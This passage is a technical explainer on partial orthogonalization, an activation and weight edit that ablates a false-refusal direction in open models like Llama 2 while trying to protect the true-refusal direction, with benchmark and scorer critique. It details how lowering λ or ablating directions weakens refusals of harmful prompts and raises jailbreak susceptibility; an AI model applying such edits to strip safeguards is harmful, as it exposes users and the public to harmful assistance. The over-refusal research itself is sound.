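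They avoided much of this by repeating the search with a penalty. The penalty applied to any direction that changed the strength of the difference-in-means direction when ablated, or whose own strength changed when they ablated the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a direction that had hardly any effect on the difference-in-means direction at any layer. A similar penalty could help in choosing *w*′, but it would require optimization, whereas Wang and colleagues' method needs only averages and a selection test.

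A simpler option would be to keep the method and measure how much it weakens true refusals. Researchers could ablate each candidate *w*′ and record how the component along *v* changes at every layer on the 32 harmful prompts already set aside. They could also calculate the refusal score on those prompts, because selecting candidates only on pseudo-harmful prompts can favor one that indirectly weakens true refusals.

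Normalization is another source of change. As Vu and Nguyen explain, the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models rescale the activation before each main block of calculation. The models divide it by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its length, and multiply each entry by a fixed weight learned in training. Ablation shortens an activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including the component along *v*.

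This enlargement is usually small. If an activation has length 100 and a component of 10 along *w*′, ablation reduces its length to 99.5, and the rescaling makes the other components about 0.5% larger than they would have been without ablation. The fixed weights could matter more, because scaling some entries more than others can make orthogonal vectors no longer orthogonal. For instance, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling their first entries gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3. A block that reads the rescaled activation could then respond to *v* and *w*′ together.

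These indirect effects may also be part of why the method works. Ablating *w*′ raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by more than 50 percentage points, which should not have happened if false refusals depended entirely on the component along *v* and the ablation left that component unchanged at every layer.

False refusals may depend partly on something other than *v*. Alternatively, pseudo-harmful prompts may first produce a strong component along *w*′, which causes later layers to increase the component along *v*. Ablating *w*′ would then prevent the false refusal by stopping that increase. In the toy model, the later layer would move the unedited pseudo-harmful prompt from (2, 3) to (4, 3), but would leave the edited one at (2, 0). Measuring the component along *v* on pseudo-harmful prompts, with and without the edit, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

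### True refusals that use other directions

Orthogonalization protects only one direction, but true refusals may use several. With the penalty described above, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each affected refusal of harmful requests but had little effect on one another or on the difference-in-means direction, though each further direction they found affected refusal less. A model could therefore keep its full component along *v* and still lose some true refusals because *w*′ overlapped with one of the other directions.

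Different reasons for refusing also have different directions. Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 categories in Gemma 2 9B, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice and requests that lacked necessary information. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety categories were generally closer to one another than to the rest.

At a similarity of 0.5, protecting the first direction leaves much of the second unprotected, because the part of the second that is orthogonal to the first has 87% of the second's length, and *w*′ can still overlap with that part. Wang and colleagues take *v* from three collections of harmful requests, so true refusals may have less protection in categories that those collections represent poorly. Averaging over a broader set of harmful requests would spread the protection more evenly but would still protect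 only one direction.

The edit could also affect replies that have nothing to do with harm. Joad and colleagues found that ablating a safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were incomplete, impossible to settle or beyond the model's abilities. Those refusals evidently rely partly on other directions that *v* does not capture. If *w*′ overlaps with those directions, the edited model might guess instead of asking for missing information or admitting that it cannot do something. A test with only harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts would miss this.

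The formula extends easily to several directions. Suppose that v̂₁, v̂₂ and so on are unit vectors at right angles to one another that together span all the true-refusal directions one wants to protect. Then

w′ = w − v̂₁(v̂₁·w) − v̂₂(v̂₂·w) − …

and ablating *w*′ leaves the activation's component along every one of them unchanged. The directions could come from different layers, different categories of harm or both.

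Chen and colleagues use a similar subtraction in a training method. A training example's gradient describes how the model's error on that example changes as the model's parameters change. They found that the gradients for harmful examples were concentrated in a few directions. Their method subtracts the components along those directions from the gradients for pseudo-harmful examples and leaves the gradients for harmful examples unchanged. This is meant to help the model learn to answer safe prompts with less interference from what it learns about refusing harmful ones.

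Their proof has the same kind of limit as the one for *w*′. It covers only the overlap within the directions they selected, and any overlap outside them remains. Selecting more directions reduces that risk but also removes more of the useful update. Ablation would involve the same tradeoff, because each direction subtracted from *w* may also contain some of what causes false refusals. The fall from 100% to 65.6% suggests that this is true of the single direction that Wang and colleagues protect.

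## Setting the strength and applying the edit

With the overlap fully removed, the edited Llama 2 7B still refused about a third of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. To fix more false refusals, Wang and colleagues subtract only part of the overlap:

w′ = w − λv̂(v̂·w)

They call this *partial orthogonalization*, where λ (lambda) is the share of the overlap they subtract. At λ = 1 the formula gives full orthogonalization, and at λ = 0 it leaves *w* unchanged. Lowering λ leaves more of the true-refusal direction in the direction they delete, so the edited model refuses both safe and harmful prompts less often.

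### How much overlap remains

Suppose *w* has length 1 and a cosine similarity of c with *v*. Its component along *v* then has length c, and the rest, at right angles to *v*, has length √(1 − c²). Partial orthogonalization shrinks the component along *v* to (1 − λ)c and does not change the rest. By Pythagoras' theorem, *w*′ has length √(1 − c² + (1 − λ)²c²), so its cosine similarity with *v* is

(1 − λ)c / √(1 − c² + (1 − λ)²c²)

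The table gives this remaining similarity for three starting similarities. The lowest, 0.41, is what Maskey and colleagues measured between comparable directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The toy example uses 0.6, and 0.95 represents a hypothetical case in which the directions are nearly parallel.

| λ | c = 0.41 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
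| 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The same λ can therefore leave quite different similarities between the two directions in different models. If the directions are nearly parallel, subtracting 80% of the overlap from *w* leaves a similarity of 0.52, because little of *w* lies outside its overlap with *v*. Reporting the remaining similarity alongside λ would make results from different models easier to compare.

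The remaining similarity also determines how much of *v* the edit directly removes. If an activation extends 10 units along *w*′, the edit removes 1.5 units along *v* at a similarity of 0.15 and 2.9 units at a similarity of 0.29.

### λ as a threshold for refusal

In the toy model, v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses a prompt when its two coordinates sum to more than 3. At λ = 1, ablation moves an ambiguous prompt from (3.3, 1.5) to (3.3, 0), and the model still refuses it.

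At λ = 0.8, the direction becomes w′ = (0.12, 0.8), or about (0.148, 0.989) after dividing by its length. Its dot product with the ambiguous prompt is about 1.97, so ablation subtracts about (0.29, 1.95). This leaves (3.01, −0.45), whose coordinates sum to 2.56, so the model answers. The harmful prompt moves from (5, 1) to (4.74, −0.71), whose coordinates sum to 4.03, so the model still refuses it.

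The next table gives the sums for these two prompts and two others. The prompt at (4, 2) is the pseudo-harmful one that full orthogonalization failed to fix, and the one at (3.5, 1) is a milder harmful request.

| Prompt | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (3.3, 1.5) | 3.30: refuses | 2.56: answers | 1.83: answers |
| Pseudo-harmful (4, 2) | 4.00: refuses | 3.08: refuses | 2.18: answers |
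| Mild harmful (3.5, 1) | 3.50: refuses | 2.78: answers | 2.06: answers |
| Harmful (5, 1) | 5.00: refuses | 4.03: refuses | 3.02: refuses |

Lowering λ here raises the amount of *v* that a prompt needs before the model refuses it. For a prompt whose second coordinate is 1, the first coordinate must exceed 3 at λ = 1, 3.76 at λ = 0.8 and 4.97 at λ = 0.6. The threshold rises for both safe and harmful prompts. At λ = 0.6 the model finally answers the pseudo-harmful prompt at (4, 2), but it has already stopped refusing the mild harmful one, and the harmful prompt at (5, 1) is only just above the threshold.

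The toy model probably exaggerates the effect. Part of each fall in the sum comes from the second coordinate dropping below zero, which the toy model counts as evidence against refusing. A real model might not respond that way.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that overlap with the refusal direction weakens true refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors that change other behaviors when added to a model's activations. Some of these vectors also changed how often adversarial prompts got past the model's refusals. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction reduced this side effect in Qwen models of every size tested and with both kinds of adversarial prompt. The experiment added vectors instead of ablating them, so it is only indirect evidence about λ. The side effect did not disappear, which suggests that overlap with a single direction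 is not the only cause.

### From a refusal to a useful answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ by asking Llama 2 7B the question about cutting the heads off fish. At λ = 1, the edited model refused. At λ = 0.8, it complied in form but gave an absurd answer, and at λ = 0.6, it gave a useful one.

Anyone choosing λ by counting refusals would wrongly count the absurd answer as a success. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how the wording of refusals in training data affects false refusals, calls such replies *pseudo-compliance*, meaning that they do not refuse but show that the model has not fully understood the prompt. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to judge replies, with separate instructions for safety tests and false-refusal tests. Their false-refusal judge produced compliance rates closer to human ratings than their safety judge or WildGuard, a widely used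 classifier that detects refusals.

A judge that is good at checking whether a model has given harmful help can be the wrong one for measuring false refusals, where it also matters whether the user got an answer to the question they asked.

It is unclear why an intermediate setting would produce an absurd answer. Perhaps the edit weakened the model's tendency to refuse, but the model still represented the request as harmful and so avoided the real question. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But one example cannot establish this, and on other prompts the model may go straight from a refusal to a useful answer.

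### How far different models tolerate a lower λ

Wang and colleagues varied λ in several models and plotted the compliance rates. Lower values generally increased compliance with harmful prompts as well as pseudo-harmful ones. Three of the models stayed relatively safe at values between 0.8 and 1, and Llama 2 13B did so even at lower values.

The 13B model may be more tolerant because its *w* and *v* overlap less. The first table shows that when the initial overlap is small, the edit does little damage to true refusals, even with λ well below 1. The 13B model was also more cautious than the 7B version before the edit. Its activations on harmful prompts may lie further past the point at which it refuses, so it could lose more of the component along *v* before it starts to answer them. Neither explanation has been tested, but comparing the cosine similarity of *w* and *v* in the two models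 would be an easy way to check the first.

The curves may also reflect changes in which candidate direction the procedure selects, such as the move to later layers in Llama 3 8B. Compliance rates could jump at any λ where the selected layer changes. Fixing the layer and token position while varying λ would isolate the effect of the overlap, but it might mean using a worse candidate at some settings.

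### Choosing a value

A sensible way to choose λ is to start at 1 and lower it in small steps, measuring compliance with both safe and harmful prompts each time. Calculating a new *w*′ takes almost no time, so most of the time is spent running the model on the test prompts.

The harder part is deciding how to weigh the two compliance rates. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) compares partial orthogonalization with four other ways of editing activations to reduce false refusals. For the methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the value that maximized

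(compliance with pseudo-harmful prompts) − (compliance with harmful prompts)

on a separate set of validation prompts. One could choose λ in the same way. In Llama 2 7B, this difference is 65.6 − 3.1 = 62.5 points with full orthogonalization and 100 − 46.1 = 53.9 points with none, so the rule prefers full orthogonalization.

However, under this rule, one more safe answer offsets one more harmful answer. A setting at which the model answered 90% of the safe prompts and 20% of the harmful ones would score 70 and beat both, even though the model would answer more than six times as many harmful prompts as with full orthogonalization. Most developers would probably reject that trade. They could instead limit the share of harmful prompts the model may answer, then choose the λ at which it answers the most safe prompts without exceeding that limit.

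Such a limit needs a fairly large set of harmful prompts. With the 32 that Wang and colleagues set aside for selecting directions, each prompt changes the measured compliance rate by about 3 percentage points. Even if the model refused all 32, its true compliance rate on similar prompts could plausibly be as high as 9%. If it refused all of 300 prompts, that upper bound would be about 1%.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* found that models mostly kept refusing plainly worded harmful requests after these edits but became easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts. A λ that looks safe on plain requests may therefore be too low for a publicly available model. Including some adversarial prompts in the validation set would be safer, although the researchers warn that this may not protect against new kinds of attack.

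### Editing the activations or the weights

Once researchers have chosen *w*′, they can either ablate this direction from the activations each time the model runs or change the model's weights once so that it never writes anything along *w*′ to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two methods are equivalent.

For the weight edit, let W be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. The new matrix is

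W′ = (I − ŵ′ŵ′ᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and ŵ′ŵ′ᵀ is the matrix that projects a vector onto ŵ′. Multiplying W by the expression in brackets therefore removes the ŵ′ component from every output of W.

For example, suppose ŵ′ = (0, 1), the direction in the toy model at λ = 1, and W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Given the input (1, 1), W produces (3, 4), and ablating ŵ′ from that output leaves (3, 0). The edited matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), so it produces (3, 0) directly from the same input.

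To see why the two methods agree throughout a model, write P for I − ŵ′ŵ′ᵀ, so that Px is the ablated version of an activation x. Suppose x has already been ablated, and the next block of the model adds an output y to it. Ablating the sum gives

P(x + y) = Px + Py = x + Py

because ablating x a second time changes nothing. It makes no difference, then, whether one ablates the whole residual stream after each block or only what the block adds. If y = Wz + b, where z is the block's internal result and b is a fixed vector called a bias, then Py = PWz + Pb. Replacing W with PW and b with Pb has the same effect as ablating at run time.

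The argument assumes that the activation has already been ablated, so this must also be true at the start of the model. The residual stream begins with the token's *embedding*, the vector that the model looks up for each token, so the edit must also ablate *w*′ from every embedding.

In Llama 3 8B, this means editing 65 matrices: the embedding matrix and, in each of the 32 layers, the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Matrices that only read from the residual stream need no change, because the stream no longer has a component along *w*′. The Llama models have no biases on the output matrices, but in a model that has them, they must be edited too.

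### Costs and practical differences

The weight edit adds no computation at inference because each edited matrix is the same size as the original.

Ablating at run time also takes very little arithmetic. An activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 entries, so each ablation takes about 16,000 operations. 65 ablations therefore take about 1 million operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself. Interrupting the model 65 times to change its activations may slow it down more than the arithmetic does.

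A more important advantage of the weight edit is that it produces an ordinary model file that works with standard software, whereas a run-time edit needs software that can change activations as the model runs. But a run-time edit is easier to switch off or adjust. Researchers can try several values of λ without saving a new model each time, and an operator could use different values for different groups of users.

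The weight edit is also irreversible unless one keeps some extra information. Many different original matrices would give the same edited one, so the edited weights alone do not determine the originals. Keeping a copy of the original model solves this. A more compact solution is to save the row vector ŵ′ᵀW for each edited matrix, since

W = W′ + ŵ′(ŵ′ᵀW)

For Llama 3 8B, these vectors contain about 720,000 numbers in total, compared with 8 billion in the model.

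### When the two edits disagree

The run-time edit is equivalent to the weight edit only if it ablates *w*′ after the embedding and after every attention and feed-forward block. If it ablates only once per layer, the feed-forward block can still read what the attention block has just written along *w*′, which the weight edit would have removed.

Both methods must also delete the whole component. Suppose a researcher removes only half of it to make the edit gentler, and the embedding writes 8 units along *w*′ while the next three blocks write none. The weight edit halves the component once, to 4 units. The run-time edit halves it after the embedding and again after each block, leaving 0.5. With 65 ablations, almost nothing that the early layers wrote along *w*′ would survive to the end. Partial orthogonalization avoids this problem because λ changes the direction, which the edit still deletes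 completely.

Some models, including the Gemma models, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to calculate the probabilities of output tokens. Editing this matrix therefore also changes the output calculation, which affects the probabilities if the final activation has a component along *w*′. The edited weights leave no such component, but the model rescales the activation's entries by fixed weights before the output calculation, which can reintroduce a small one. Keeping an unedited copy of the matrix for the output restores exact agreement.

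Gemma 2 poses another difficulty because it also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The fixed weights in this step can turn an output orthogonal to *w*′ into one that is not. Researchers could adjust the formula for these weights, but the normalization also divides by a quantity that depends on the output itself, so the size of the normalized output would still differ slightly from its size under the run-time edit. For such a model, ablating at run time is the simpler way to get exactly the intended edit.

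Rounding causes small differences in any model. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers, so rounding the edited matrices leaves a slight component along *w*′. Running both versions on the same prompts and measuring this component after every block is a useful check. The component should be close to zero everywhere, and a large value would show in which block the edit went wrong.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* applies its edits only at a chosen layer and token position, on the grounds that this should disturb the model's other abilities less. Changing a weight matrix cannot reproduce such a narrow edit because it affects every token position. After a narrow edit, later layers can also write the removed component back, which could make the edit less effective.

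### Adding the true-refusal direction

Wang and colleagues also tested whether they could strengthen true refusals by adding *v* to the activations while ablating *w*′. The model refused more, but its general performance got worse. Its scores fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and on ARC-C, a set of difficult school science questions. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose.

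Adding a direction is less selective than ablating one. Ablation removes only an activation's component along the direction, so a prompt whose activations have almost no component along *w*′ is nearly unaffected. Adding *v* shifts the activations by the same amount on every prompt, including prompts about algebra or chemistry that have nothing to do with refusal. This shift can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

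Adding *v* also brings back some false refusals. After full orthogonalization, the toy model answered a harmful prompt that ended at (2.5, 0) and a pseudo-harmful one that ended at (2, 0). Adding (0.8, 0) moves them to (3.3, 0) and (2.8, 0), so the model refuses the harmful prompt and still answers the pseudo-harmful one. Adding (1.5, 0) makes the model refuse both. Lowering λ raises the threshold along *v* and adding *v* lowers it, so the two effects would partly cancel if both were used.

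Joad and colleagues observed the same tradeoff when they added 11 refusal directions to activations at different strengths. Their test set was balanced so that the model initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. Refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose with strength. The gap between the two rates was largest at intermediate strengths and closed as the strength increased further. If researchers do add *v*, a moderate amount will probably work better than a large one, but no strength avoids the tradeoff entirely.

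In Wang and colleagues' test, only the score on TruthfulQA improved. This benchmark measures whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, and many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which chat models are trained to treat cautiously. Arditi and colleagues had seen TruthfulQA scores fall when they removed refusal, and they suggested this overlap in subject matter as the reason. Adding *v* probably raised the score by making the model more inclined to reject doubtful claims. The model is unlikely to have become more knowledgeable, because its scores on MMLU and ARC-C fell.

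### Diagnosing a poor result

These corrections often work against each other, so after any change researchers need to measure compliance with safe and harmful prompts again.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model still refuses many safe prompts | Those refusals depend mostly on *v* | Lower λ in small steps |
| The model answers more harmful prompts | *w*′ still overlaps with *v*, at this layer or another | Raise λ, then check the similarity with *v* at every layer |
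| Replies comply but misread the question | The edit has weakened refusal only partly | Judge whole replies, then try a slightly lower λ |
| The refusal score falls but the replies still refuse | The edit mainly affects the first token | Choose a candidate from an earlier layer |
| Ordinary answers get worse | The direction disturbs harmless prompts, or the added *v* is too strong | Tighten the KL limit, or add less *v* |
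| Run-time and weight edits give different replies | The weight edit missed a matrix or bias, or normalization interferes | Measure the component along *w*′ after each block |

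## Testing the edited model

A test of the edit has to measure compliance with safe prompts, refusal of harmful prompts and general ability, all on the same edited model. A model could get a perfect score on safe prompts by answering everything, or on harmful prompts by refusing everything. An edit could also damage a model's knowledge or writing without changing how often it refuses.

How often a model refuses safe prompts can be a poor predictor of how it handles harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused safe prompts and how often they gave harmful replies to harmful ones. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter Indian model, refused 40.7% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench but still gave harmful replies to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures.

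In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger link. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted only answers that were themselves harmful, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both results are reasons to test safe and harmful prompts together. If the link is strong, a rise in compliance with safe prompts may just mean the model has become less cautious about everything.

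### The test sets

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. Some types use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of an alarming word or the private details of a fictional character. The researchers then changed the safe prompts as little as possible to make them harmful, for example by replacing "a Python process" with "a person". There are only 200 unsafe prompts because each one in the discrimination and privacy types is the counterpart of two safe prompts.

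These pairs make XSTest a good test of whether a model reacts to a word or to the whole request. But the prompts are all short, simple questions in English. Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing XSTest reveals a specific weakness, passing it does not show that a model is well calibrated in general.

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench automatically. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one as five prompts that should look harmful but be safe. Three larger models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they voted that a prompt was unsafe, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the collection if the three judged the answer harmless.

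OR-Bench-Hard contains prompts from this collection that at least three large models refused. The models Cui and colleagues listed for this selection include Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Choosing prompts this way greatly raises refusal rates. Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% of OR-Bench-Hard but only 16.5% of the full collection. Cui and colleagues say the full collection better reflects normal use.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They compiled over a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, then checked the questions by hand and corrected the grammar. The set has 300 questions for testing and 50 held in reserve.

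Wang and colleagues test the edited model on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which was not among the collections they used to find the true-refusal direction. They don't describe using any jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) in this test, so their results probably cover only the plain requests.

### Disputed labels

The labels in OR-Bench-Hard are the most disputed. Cui and colleagues had two experts check 1,319 prompts, and at least one expert flagged 38 of them (2.9%). After further review, the researchers considered only about nine prompts debatable.

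In *ORFuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a very different result when they asked 20 volunteers to rate a random tenth of the prompts. By majority vote, the volunteers judged about half of the supposedly safe prompts to be toxic. One of these was a request for ways to express controversial opinions online while avoiding detection. The average toxicity rating was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for XSTest's safe prompts and 0.86 for OR-Bench's openly harmful ones.

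The two groups were probably answering different questions. Cui and colleagues count a prompt as safe if a model could give a helpful answer without causing harm, even if some people might ask it for bad reasons. The volunteers said whether the prompt was toxic, and they agreed with one another only moderately. For example, they split evenly on a request for help making a convincing university degree as a prop. Both papers also promote their own test sets, so neither is a neutral source.

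Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report in *DDOR* that many of the prompts OR-Bench labels safe are unsafe. They are just as critical of the prompts that *ORFuzz* generates, nearly half of which ask a model to repeat a sentence that is often plainly malicious.

The edited Llama 2 7B answered 65.6% of OR-Bench-Hard. If half of the benchmark's prompts are harmful, as the volunteers thought, then the harmful prompts it answered make up at least 15.6% of the test set, and Wang and colleagues would have counted each of those answers as a success.

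XSTest has less of this problem. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes disagreements about XSTest's labels to ambiguous prompts or overcautious judges rather than systematic mislabelling. The volunteers' low toxicity ratings support that view.

### Deciding whether a reply is a refusal

The easiest way to score replies is string matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it starts with a stock refusal phrase. Researchers can also use a trained classifier, ask a language model to judge each reply, or have people read them.

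Röttger and colleagues compared string matching and a GPT-4 judge with their own reading of the replies to XSTest. At least two of them read each reply, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of cases. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each method counted as refused, including partial refusals.

| Model | Safe: people | Safe: strings | Safe: GPT-4 | Harmful: people | Harmful: strings | Harmful: GPT-4 |
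|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 | 100 | 98.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 29.6 | 26.8 | 16.0 | 100 | 95.5 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 96.5 | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 88.0 |

On safe prompts, both automatic methods ranked the models in the same order as the human readers did, but the refusal rates they gave were often far off. On harmful prompts, string matching put the guarded Mistral model's refusal rate about 30 percentage points too low. It also wrongly counted GPT-4's reply to a question about a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply began with an apology.

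String matching works better when researchers adapt the phrases to the models. Cui and colleagues looked for each model's usual refusal phrases in its replies to 10,000 prompts. On six models, their phrase list gave refusal rates only 0.2 to 5.5 points lower than a GPT-4 judge did.

The edit may change the error rate of string matching, which would distort a before-and-after comparison more than a constant error would. Wang and colleagues choose the direction that most reduces the probability of opening tokens such as "I", and ten of the 13 phrases on their string-matching list start with "I". If the edited model still refuses but opens differently, string matching will count the refusal as an answer. The reply that takes stealing a heart literally would also count as compliance.

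Wang and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found that string matching caught most refusals of pseudo-harmful prompts but differed slightly from human judgment on harmful ones. They therefore used WildGuard, which can detect harmful replies as well as refusals, for their main results on harmful prompts.

The choice of scorer changes how safe the edit looks. The edited Llama 2 7B answered one more of the 128 harmful test prompts than the original when scored by string matching, but about five more when scored by WildGuard (a rise in compliance from 1.6% to 5.4%). The earlier comparison of the raw and corrected directions used string matching, so it may have made the correction look safer than it is.

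Language models also judge harm inconsistently. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B score the same replies from 21 models. The two judges' false-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge rated 0.11% of the replies to harmful prompts as harmful, and the other rated 1.12% as harmful. Most disagreements involved replies that mixed warnings with some help.

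One author also read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. The two counts can't be based on the same labels, because they total more than 50 and a reader can't agree with two conflicting labels at once. The author may have treated a refusal and a harmless answer as equivalent when counting agreement. The check is therefore weak evidence for preferring either judge.

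### Compliance and good answers

Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate or irrelevant. That is reasonable for a test of refusal, but the absurd advice about fish heads would also count as full compliance.

An edited model can appear to comply with a harmful prompt when it has not. Wang and colleagues ablated the uncorrected false-refusal direction in Gemma 7B, then asked the model for an article arguing that 5G causes COVID-19. It wrote an article arguing that the claim was false. In another example, an edited Llama 2 7B offered to help build a shop extension that would set prices by ethnicity, then refused. A scorer that checks only the opening would count this refusal as harmful compliance.

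The refusal rate measured before editing can also depend on the scorer. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and found that Llama 2 13B refused 57% of OKTest, while Wang and colleagues found 33% for the same model using string matching. The two teams may also have used different samples or prompt formats, so the scorer might not explain the entire difference.

### Results for the five models

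Wang and colleagues tested five models before and after ablating *w*′. The table gives compliance rates in percent, which should rise in the first three columns and stay low in the last two. The final column covers 128 requests from the same three collections that supplied the harmful prompts for *v*.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard subset | OKTest | JailbreakBench | Other harmful prompts |
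|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 3.2 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 | 4 → 6 | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 | 3 → 5 | 1.6 → 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 | 2 → 4 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 2.3 → 0.8 |

The edit reduced false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard in all five models, and by 20 points or more in four of them. However, Llama 3 8B still refused about half of the prompts, and the two larger Llama 2 models refused about 70%.

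On average, compliance rose by 26 points on OR-Bench-Hard, but only 12 on the hard XSTest subset and 2 on OKTest. The prompts used to extract and select *w*′ also came from OR-Bench-Hard. The test prompts were different, but they came from the same generator and had passed through the same filters, so the direction may partly fit features specific to that dataset.

Llama 3 8B already answered 96% of OKTest, so it had almost no room to improve. The other four models had plenty of room, and their scores changed by −1 to +6 points. The OKTest scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 questions, and changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues cite the gains on XSTest and OKTest as evidence that the direction generalizes, but the XSTest results give this only some support and the OKTest results hardly any.

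Wang and colleagues picked the 66 prompts in the XSTest subset for their high refusal scores in Llama 2 7B. This is why that model originally answered only 13.6% of them and had so much room to improve. The subset is also a poor measure of difficulty for other models, since Llama 3 8B answered 86.4% of the prompts before it was edited. Gemma's gain of 1.5 points amounts to one prompt.

Results on difficult subsets also overstate the change users would notice. The edit removed about 60% of Llama 2 7B's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. If it removed the same proportion on the full OR-Bench collection, refusals would fall from 16.5% to about 6.7%, a drop of 10 points compared with 51 on OR-Bench-Hard. The proportion might be higher on easier prompts, but Wang and colleagues do not report a test on the full collection.

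### How much safety the edit costs

Compliance with harmful prompts stayed low, but the tests were too small to measure modest changes. A rise from 3% to 5% on JailbreakBench is two more prompts out of 100. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the results, calculated with the Wilson method, which suits rates near zero. The table's counts are the whole numbers closest to the published percentages.

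| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, OR-Bench-Hard | 19 of 128 (9.7% to 22.0%) | 84 of 128 (57.0% to 73.3%) |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 3 of 100 (1.0% to 8.5%) | 5 of 100 (2.2% to 11.2%) |
| Llama 2 7B, other harmful prompts | 2 of 128 (0.4% to 5.5%) | 7 of 128 (2.7% to 10.9%) |
| Llama 3 8B, other harmful prompts | 4 of 128 (1.2% to 7.8%) | 8 of 128 (3.2% to 11.8%) |

The intervals for OR-Bench-Hard are far apart, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gain. The intervals for harmful prompts overlap heavily, and those results are compatible both with no loss of safety and with a severalfold increase in harmful compliance.

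A more sensitive test compares how the two versions of the model responded to each prompt, since both received the same prompts. Only prompts on which the two versions behaved differently provide information about the edit. If the edit had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change from refusal to compliance or from compliance to refusal.

Llama 3 8B's compliance with the other harmful prompts about doubled. In the most damaging case, if four prompts changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%, counting both directions. That is too high to rule out chance. The same calculation gives 6.25% for Llama 2 7B's rise from two to seven.

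Llama 2 7B looks worse when the two harmful test sets are combined. It complied with 5 of 228 prompts before the edit and 12 afterwards. If only seven prompts changed, all from refusal to compliance, the probability that they would all change in the same direction by chance is 1.6%. That would be fairly good evidence of harm, although choosing the worst of five models makes such a result more likely by chance. Wang and colleagues do not say how many prompts changed in each direction, so 1.6% is the lowest possible value.

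Across all five models and both sets, harmful compliance rose from 34 to 47 of 1,140 replies, or from 3.0% to 4.1%. Gemma and Llama 2 70B became slightly safer, while the other three became less safe. The edit probably reduces some models' safety a little, but it's hard to say how much from these results.

The results for Llama 2 7B were better in a separate test on all of XSTest, which two people helped to score. The edited model complied with none of the 200 unsafe prompts, so its true compliance rate on similar prompts is probably below 2%. However, these prompts may be easy to refuse, since the original Llama 2 70B did not fully comply with any of them either when Röttger and colleagues tested it.

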